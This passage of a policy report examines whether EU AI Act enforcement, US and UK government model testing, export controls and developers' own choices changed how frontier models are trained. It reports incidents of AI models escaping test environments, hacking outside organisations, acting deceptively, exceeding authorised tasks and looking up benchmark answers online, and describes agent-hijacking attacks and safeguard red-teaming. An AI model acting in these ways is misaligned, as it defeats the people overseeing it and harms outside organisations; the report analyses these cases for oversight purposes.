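Meta refused to sign the Code, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). The company supported that chapter but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

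Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta and xAI have to show by other means that they meet the requirements the Code would have covered. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits give companies a reason to sign the Code, but not necessarily to change how they train their models.

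### Respecting publishers' opt-outs

Apertus, a family of open models built by Swiss public institutions, is the clearest example of developers changing training data with European rules in mind. They trained the largest model in the first release, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that states which automated crawlers may copy their pages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) describes removing material from sites that block popular AI crawlers, and applying each block to copies of the site dating back to 2013. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 would also be removed. The Code is less demanding, since it asks signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl.

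The rule removed about 8 percent of the English web text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The developers also changed the training objective so that, at each step, the model learned from most but not all of the tokens in a passage. This made it less likely to memorise long passages and repeat them word for word.

The best measurement of how respecting opt-outs affects performance comes from a separate experiment on smaller models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the text that publishers had opted out of providing. Leaving out this text hardly reduced general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. A developer of a general chatbot could probably respect opt-outs with little loss of performance, while one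 building a medical assistant might need to buy licences.

How much data a developer loses also depends on how it treats sites whose wishes it doesn't know. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extended the models to images, removing sites known to have opted out eliminated about 2 percent of one large collection of images and text. Keeping only sites listed in the developers' robots.txt database would have eliminated about 96 percent. Both rules respect known refusals, so a commercial developer has an obvious reason to choose the first.

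Apertus shows that legal requirements can change training data and the training objective. It is much weaker evidence about commercial developers, because its makers wanted to show that a compliant open model was possible. They might have respected opt-outs without the AI Act, since copyright law already let publishers reserve their rights.

To find out whether the Act changed a commercial model, researchers would need lists of its training data from before and after August 2025. A drop in text from sites that had opted out would suggest that the Act had an effect. Researchers would also have to rule out that the sites had become better at blocking crawlers, or that the developer had started paying for licences because of lawsuits in the United States.

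### The pauses at Meta and X

Two of the largest American platforms have held back European data from training, but because of privacy law.

Meta planned to start training AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe in June 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's use of personal data in the EU, asked it to wait, and Meta paused the plan that month. Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, a few days after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. It had by then given users longer notice and a simpler form for objecting. Meta thus postponed using the posts by about 11 months, and the models it trained in that time presumably lacked them.

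X had already started using Europeans' posts to train Grok when the same regulator took it to the High Court in Dublin in August 2024. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August that year, and made the commitment permanent in September. The commitment covered no other posts, and in April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which suggests that X had not stopped using such posts altogether.

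The regulator's role in these upstream changes is unusually clear, because Meta acted after a specific request and X after a court case. But neither company was preparing for a test of a finished model. The EU's privacy law governs the use of personal data, so an authority can intervene when a company starts adding the data to a training set, or even earlier. Developers publish the training summary required by the Act only after they have finished using the data.

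### Whether developers stop short of the threshold

A developer could avoid the systemic-risk duties by training with less compute, but the leading companies show no sign of doing this. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the threshold for these duties. A developer competing with the most advanced models would lose far more by staying below the threshold than it would gain by avoiding the paperwork.

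Avoidance is more plausible among developers just behind them. A rough check is to estimate a model's pre-training compute with a standard approximation, six times its active parameters times its training tokens. The developers of the following open-weight models published both figures.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Approximate compute (10^24 operations) |
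|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 38 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 |

The threshold is 10 on this scale, and none of the models is just below it. The three Chinese models used between 30 and 48 percent of that amount of compute. A developer who only wanted to avoid the EU's duties could have trained a considerably better model and still stayed under the threshold. More likely, these models used less compute because they activate only a small part of their parameters for each token and because Chinese companies have had trouble buying advanced chips.

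Five models from 2024 and 2025 cannot settle the question, particularly as the Commission had no enforcement powers then. A better test would group many recent models into narrow bands of compute and check whether unusually many fall just below 10^25 and unusually few just above it. Efficiency gains would produce a different pattern, because they reduce compute at every scale and 10^25 has no special technical significance. The counts below are invented.

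| Compute (10^24 operations) | No effect | Efficiency gains | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 to 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 to 12.5 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 12.5 to 15.6 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Researchers could then check whether the pile is absent among models from before December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, and among models that their developers don't offer in Europe. The main difficulty is that outsiders' compute estimates can easily be wrong by more than the width of a band, which would spread any pile across neighbouring bands. The Commission has better figures for models above the threshold, because developers must report them. For models below it, the AI Office would have to ask for the technical documentation, which covers computing resources.

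The rules also make it harder for a developer to benefit from stopping just below the limit, for example at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit covers cumulative compute, so a developer that stops pre-training there and then adds a lot of reinforcement learning can still cross it. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

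An easier way to avoid the duties is to build on another company's model. The Commission generally regards the second company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. A company could therefore add up to 10^25 operations of training to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 without taking on a provider's duties.

### Models kept out of Europe

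Some developers have responded to European rules by restricting where people may use a model. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold from the EU its coming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The licences for the image-capable Llama 3.2 models and for Llama 4 excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that contained the models. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has also excluded the EU from its licences for several Hunyuan models.

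Such a licence changes who may lawfully use the weights but not the weights themselves, so an American who downloads Llama 4 gets the same model that Meta would have given a European. Meta's complaint in 2024 was also mainly about using European data under privacy law, and it made both announcements and released both sets of models before the Act's general-purpose duties began. These withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how the Act affects training, though they do show that a large company may choose to give up some European users rather than resolve its legal doubts.

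### From voluntary talks to formal inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists powers to demand documents, access models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

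The AI Office can test a model much as an American or British institute would, but without the developer's consent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can do so if documents prove insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. Its access can extend to source code. A developer who expects such an evaluation has a reason to improve the model itself, but a weaker one than under a system that tests every model.

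The AI Office still prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as the "first tool of choice". These talks may already have changed how companies train models, but they are private, so outsiders cannot know. The office's capacity is also limited. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

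The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

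A more serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Later questions covered how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

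If the Commission publishes the companies' answers, they could become some of the best evidence on whether European enforcement affects training. A company might report that it retrained a model to stay within its authorised task, or only that it isolated its test environment better. Even retraining would probably have several causes, because both companies had strong reasons to prevent another such incident regardless of the Commission's questions.

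By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this means that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. In October, lawyers objected to the investigations on the same grounds.

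The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act does not exempt everything before release. They treat all stages of development as part of the life of one model and require continuous risk assessment from the start of pre-training, which would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as using it in processes essential to a service for customers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four readings of the Act's scope that would cover models used inside a company, and tests them against the research exceptions.

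If a model attacks an outside company during a test in March and the developer releases it in Europe in June, the Commission can argue that the Act covered the March test. That argument is much harder to make about the same attack if the developer abandons the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A broad exemption would remove much of the Act's influence on training. The AI Office could still examine the documents for a released model, but developers would have less reason to fear questions about risks they ignored during training. Under a narrow exemption, the Office could ask about a training run while the developer still had time to change it.

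### Did the Code change what leading companies do?

The Code seems to have mostly written down existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google published one in 2024, before the first draft of the Code. All three already tested their models for such capabilities and tuned them to refuse dangerous requests. If they would have continued without the Code, signing it added some reporting work but changed little in their training.

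Defenders of the Code reply that a rule can matter most to companies that do less than the leaders. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. It signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of that month and published a report on the model in August. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the report, but xAI had also faced public criticism, and a company can publish a report without changing its model.

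A rule can also stop a company from abandoning its own promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that relaxes a voluntary policy mainly risks its reputation, but it can be fined for falling short of Article 55. This protection is limited because signatories of the Code largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and could defend a looser definition. The AI Office also depends heavily on what signatories tell it. According to an open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

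The argument that the law stops companies from dropping safeguards is hard to test, because a company that keeps a safeguard might have kept it anyway. The most useful case would be a company that dropped some safety tuning elsewhere but kept it in its European version. Companies that sell one model worldwide will rarely provide such a comparison.

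## Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

American and British testers need a developer's consent to test a model, whereas the European Commission does not. But they often get access before the public does, and developers tell them a lot about how the model's safeguards work. If cooperation alone can change how models are trained, it should be doing so in these two countries.

### From two agreements to an accord

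In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the Commerce Department body later known as CAISI. The agreements were to give the government access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other leading developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, officials have since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

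Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. A poor result could therefore have influenced when a developer released a model, or in what form.

The executive order of June 2026 added a classified hacking benchmark, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and a voluntary access period of up to 30 days for models that reach the benchmark's threshold.

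Thirty days is enough time to build a filter or redo some safety tuning, but usually not to repeat pre-training. To change pre-training, a developer would have to consult the agencies much earlier, which the order allows. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests a simpler step, which is for developers to consider whether their release dates need to allow for the 30 days.

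The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the secrecy, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

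On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

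The accord itself set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord addresses training more directly than the June order does, because its controls are meant to apply during training as well as after release. But the companies set their own minimum standards, so a company could comply by writing down what it already does.

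### Who can stop a release

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release, and the June order doesn't give the NSA that power either. But the Commerce Department can use export-control law to restrict who can access a model, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either version. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

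The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

The Commerce Department can restrict foreign access to a model, which in practice can make it unavailable to everybody. It used this power after a release, but could presumably use it before one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the restriction unprecedented, and infers its legal basis because the government had not published the letter. Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, later identified one basis as a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

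The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The letter gives no further detail, and Axios describes the whole arrangement as ad hoc.

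Developers now know that a bad finding can be expensive even though testing is voluntary. If a model earns $20 million a day and its developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a bad finding will lead to another 19-day suspension, the expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $20 million, or $19 million. Avoiding that loss could justify a better filter or more safety tuning, but not a new pre-training run costing hundreds of millions.

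### The dispute over who tests first

Britain's access to American models became uncertain in September 2026. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5 while access to that model was also restricted. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the institute could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

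The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

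The dispute was about when testers get access, which affects what a developer can do with their results. If British testers see a model only after launch, the developer can still use their findings to train its successor.

### Why refusal training barely affects some tests

Refusal training has little effect on test results when testers receive a model with its refusals removed. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks when it never refuses. If safety tuning makes it refuse 90 percent of such requests, it completes about six of the tasks for an ordinary user. If the developer then raises the refusal rate to 99 percent, it completes fewer than one on average. A tester whose copy never refuses would record 60 completed tasks both before and after the improvement.

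To lower that score, the developer would have to make the model worse at hacking. Few developers would want to do this for the sake of the test, because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming, which customers pay for. Under the June order, the formal consequence of a high score is also not a failing grade but a designation and the opportunity to give the government early access.

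Testing a model without refusals is still sensible because it shows what somebody could do with the model after getting past its safeguards or stealing its weights. Governments also test the safeguards by trying to defeat them, and the developer has more ways to improve the result of those tests.

| What the tester receives | What the test measures | What could improve the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model with refusals removed | Dangerous ability | Removing knowledge or skills |
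| Model with refusals but no filters | How easily the refusals fail | Safety tuning |
| Finished service | How easily the whole system fails | Safety tuning, filters or account bans |
| Filter alone | What the filter misses | A better filter |

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI access to models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could examine others separately.

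### What developers say they changed

In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half the time they could take control of the computer systems it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so it almost certainly changed the software around the model.

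UK AISI's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse lasted longer. From May to August 2025 the two teams met roughly every week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing its products, enforcing its usage policies better and training its classifiers further.

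A classifier is a smaller AI model that checks requests or answers for signs of danger. A company that announces it has "trained" a better classifier has improved this external filter without changing the main model's weights.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process. Government teams tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after the company launched Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. After one attack, Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture because a patch would have fixed only that attack. The change was substantial, but Anthropic made it outside the main model. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for nuclear misuse, which it runs on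 conversations with Claude.

The suspension of Fable 5 put far more pressure on Anthropic and also led it to add a filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The tradeoff is that the classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

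Retraining the main model was probably never a realistic way to end the suspension, because Anthropic was losing users with every extra day. It had more time before the launch. In the month beforehand, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards while also helping the government develop the approach behind the June order. Some of Fable 5's defences come from teaching the model to decline requests, so part of this work may have involved training. But Anthropic attributes its caution to the model's unusual hacking ability, which would have worried it even without a government review.

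| Test or government action | Change that followed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws fixed | External software |
| UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Better classifiers and product settings | External filter |
| CAISI and UK AISI tests of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Patches and a new architecture | External filter |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | New classifier | External filter |
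| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Suspension, then return to approved users first | Access and timing |
| UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5, 2026 | Tighter containment and a pause in some outside hacking tests | Access |
| The same findings | Less harmful behaviour in simulations of Mythos 5.1 | Possibly safety tuning |

Only the last row points to a change in the main model. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Ticong, AISI's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. Anthropic accepted that the model's behaviour had contributed, along with failures in security controls. It later found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

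A drop that large probably reflects different training, since the simulations tested the model's own behaviour. It is much less clear that the British findings led to that training. The institute reported them only weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, and Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own tests that summer. Anthropic cautions that the simulations do not predict real behaviour, and a model may behave better than usual when a situation looks like a test.

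This evidence does not show that government tests rarely affect training, because much of the published work was designed to test filters. If a company asks a team to attack a classifier, the team will mostly find faults in the classifier. The companies also chose what to publish. The AI Security Institute welcomed both companies' accounts in 2025, and it describes helping developers strengthen their systems' security as one purpose of its work.

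### Delays the companies attribute to their own standards

Developers made the largest recent interventions. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

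Shelving GPT-6.1 changed the timing of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may have trained that model differently because of what it had found in GPT-6.1, but the reason given for shelving GPT-6.1 doesn't establish this.

Anthropic intervened earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Unlike a delay just before release, a delay before pre-training leaves time to change the data or the training objective, though it doesn't itself change either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities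 by a median of only two to three days.

Both companies had some reason to attribute their delays to their own standards. Trump had said that AI firms should police themselves, and a company that appears to do this weakens the case for binding rules. The June suspension may also have made executives more cautious. But neither company has linked its delay to a government test, and their explanations are specific enough to accept for now.

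The kind of problem found also helps explain why these responses went beyond filters. The government tests that companies have described mostly concerned misuse, where a person asks for something dangerous and a filter can recognise the request. A filter is much less useful when a model deceives its user or exceeds its instructions during an ordinary task. A developer who finds that problem has to retrain the model, restrict what it can do, or wait. UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5 also concerned this kind of problem, which may be why they are the only ones followed by a likely change in training.

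### Private feedback and secret thresholds

Some of the influence of government testing could be invisible to outsiders. Anthropic says that CAISI and UK AISI had access at various stages of model development, and that it spoke to them daily during critical periods. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the June scheme may face more probing questions about their training data. Some testing takes place in classified settings, so a developer may be unable to explain publicly why it changed something.

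Such a change could also take little work. If testers hand over 500 prompts that got past a safeguard, the developer can use them to improve its classifier right away and add them to the safety tuning of its next model. Users of the later model would see only that it refused more reliably, and the developer might not record which refusals resulted from a government team's testing.

The opposite argument is that developers have no target to train towards. A Chinese company can tune its model until it meets the national standard's published pass marks, whereas the NSA's benchmark and threshold are secret, and a developer faces few formal consequences for exceeding the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent, federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. That would make the results more credible but would not give developers a pass mark.

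This argument applies well to the NSA's benchmark. It applies less well to the detailed attacks that CAISI and UK AISI carry out, because a developer that receives a list of failures doesn't need a pass mark. But companies that have described such feedback used it mainly to improve filters. Hidden effects on training are plausible, especially on later models, but there is little public evidence that they have been large.

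The auditors whom the six companies are hiring could investigate whether government assessments change how models are trained. They could compare the dates of government findings with changes to the training data and safety tuning, and ask the staff who made the changes why. Under the accord, however, the auditors report to a committee of each company's board, so the public may never see their conclusions.

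## Removing hacking and weapons material from training

The government tests that American developers have described mostly led to better filters. Developers that publish their weights can't rely on filters. The clearest change to training on record came from one of them, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which removed hacking-related data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

### How much difference the removal made

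*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed the data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. The company kept its general programming material.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the company traced this to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and the final tuning) and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises.

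To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained with the material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for Moonshot's previous model and a Chinese rival.

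| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed (released) | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept (not released) | 90.5 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than K3. It scored 47.7 points higher than K3, and without the removal the gap would have been 57.2 points. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

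An attacker might make up the difference with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the twin would succeed on about 54 percent of single attempts and the released model on about 42 percent. The released model would then need five attempts to do at least as well as the twin did in three. But some tasks may be beyond the released model no matter how many attempts it gets, so this calculation probably understates the removal's effect.

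The test may also have been very small. All four scores match what a test of 21 tasks would produce, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. (A multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63, would also fit.) If there were only 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. If the two versions differed only on those two tasks, and chance decided which version solved each one, the released model would miss both a quarter of the time. Removing hacking data plausibly makes a model worse at hacking, but the 9.5-point figure could be far from the true effect.

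*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The results confirm that Kimi is a capable hacker, but only a test of the twin could show how much more capable Kimi would have been with the data left in.

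### Why a twin does not reveal the motive

The twin isolates the effect of the removal, which a comparison with K3 could not do because K3 also had much less training. But the twin cannot show why Moonshot removed the data, because the company trained both versions of K3.1 Pro under the same laws, foreign pressure and management. Comparing companies or checking dated internal records could help to answer that question.

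### Did China's draft export controls cause it?

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced the model, China's commerce and science ministries published draft changes to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

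This draft's publication almost certainly didn't cause the removal, because Moonshot AI would have had only a week to clean its data, repeat a large reinforcement-learning run and test the result. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of task. The company must have settled on the data well before 16 October. It may have heard about the draft in advance, but there is no public evidence that it did.

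The removal would also have been a poor way to prepare for the draft. A model that solves 81 percent of exploit tasks is still a powerful tool for attacking software, so losing 9.5 points seems unlikely to take it out of a restricted category.

A developer worried about the draft had a better reason to publish early, because, according to Xinhua, the controls would exempt AI technology already in the public domain through open source. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, before public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. But there is little sign that Moonshot hurried, since it promised K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days of launch and K3's within 11.

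The draft could still influence later models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 of the additions as prohibited and 26 as restricted, and reports that companies could export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft leaves some digital services outside the controls on exporting large models, and that some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October. If the final rules treat new open weights as exports, a Chinese developer could face a government review before publishing weights but not before selling foreigners access to the same model. Some developers would then probably stop publishing weights rather than retrain their models.

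DeepSeek and Z.ai would face the same rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the weights of Z.ai's latest model became available around the time of the draft. If all three companies cut hacking data from models they train after October 2026, and foreign open-weight developers do not, the draft would be a much more convincing explanation for the cuts than it is for K3.1 Pro.

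The chatbot filing is an even less likely cause, because China's published standard mostly concerns political and other content.

### American pressure, reputation and the company's own reason

American pressure fits the timing better. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Removing hacking data would not address either accusation, but a company facing them might want to avoid giving Washington another reason to complain.

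K3 launched as an online service on 16 July, and its weights were due by 27 July. On 23 July, a government test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

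Moonshot could therefore expect the same testers to examine K3's successor, and it had three months to prepare. Removing data was also a sensible response to the finding about safeguards, because users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. But the testers could not block the release, and a company worried about their findings would presumably have removed more data. Moonshot instead released a model that later matched a leading American one.

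Concern for its reputation is harder to rule out as Moonshot's reason for removing the hacking data. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. On Moonshot's own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model, but the version with the hacking data would have beaten it. Removing the data may have spared Moonshot press coverage saying it had published the world's best free hacking tool.

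The company's stated reason is that it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argues that open models help defenders inspect old and neglected software, and that capability should spread gradually. It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

Several facts support this explanation. The cut was modest, which makes sense if the aim was only to stay behind the leaders. AISI also found the released model roughly level with a model from four months earlier. In the accounts by Baptista and Maier, Moonshot doesn't mention a regulator among its reasons. This omission is weak evidence against American pressure, which a Chinese company would hardly want to admit to. It is stronger evidence against Chinese pressure, since Moonshot might have gained some goodwill in Beijing by presenting the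 removal as support for the new policy.

Moonshot's stated aim, probably mixed with concern for its reputation, is therefore the best-supported cause of the removal. The July test may have contributed. This evidence is not enough to estimate how much data Moonshot would have removed if nobody in government had paid attention.

### Earlier filters for weapons material

American developers were filtering weapons material before Moonshot removed its hacking data. OpenAI said it filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of the training data for GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. It reused those filters, with particular attention to biology, for its gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025.

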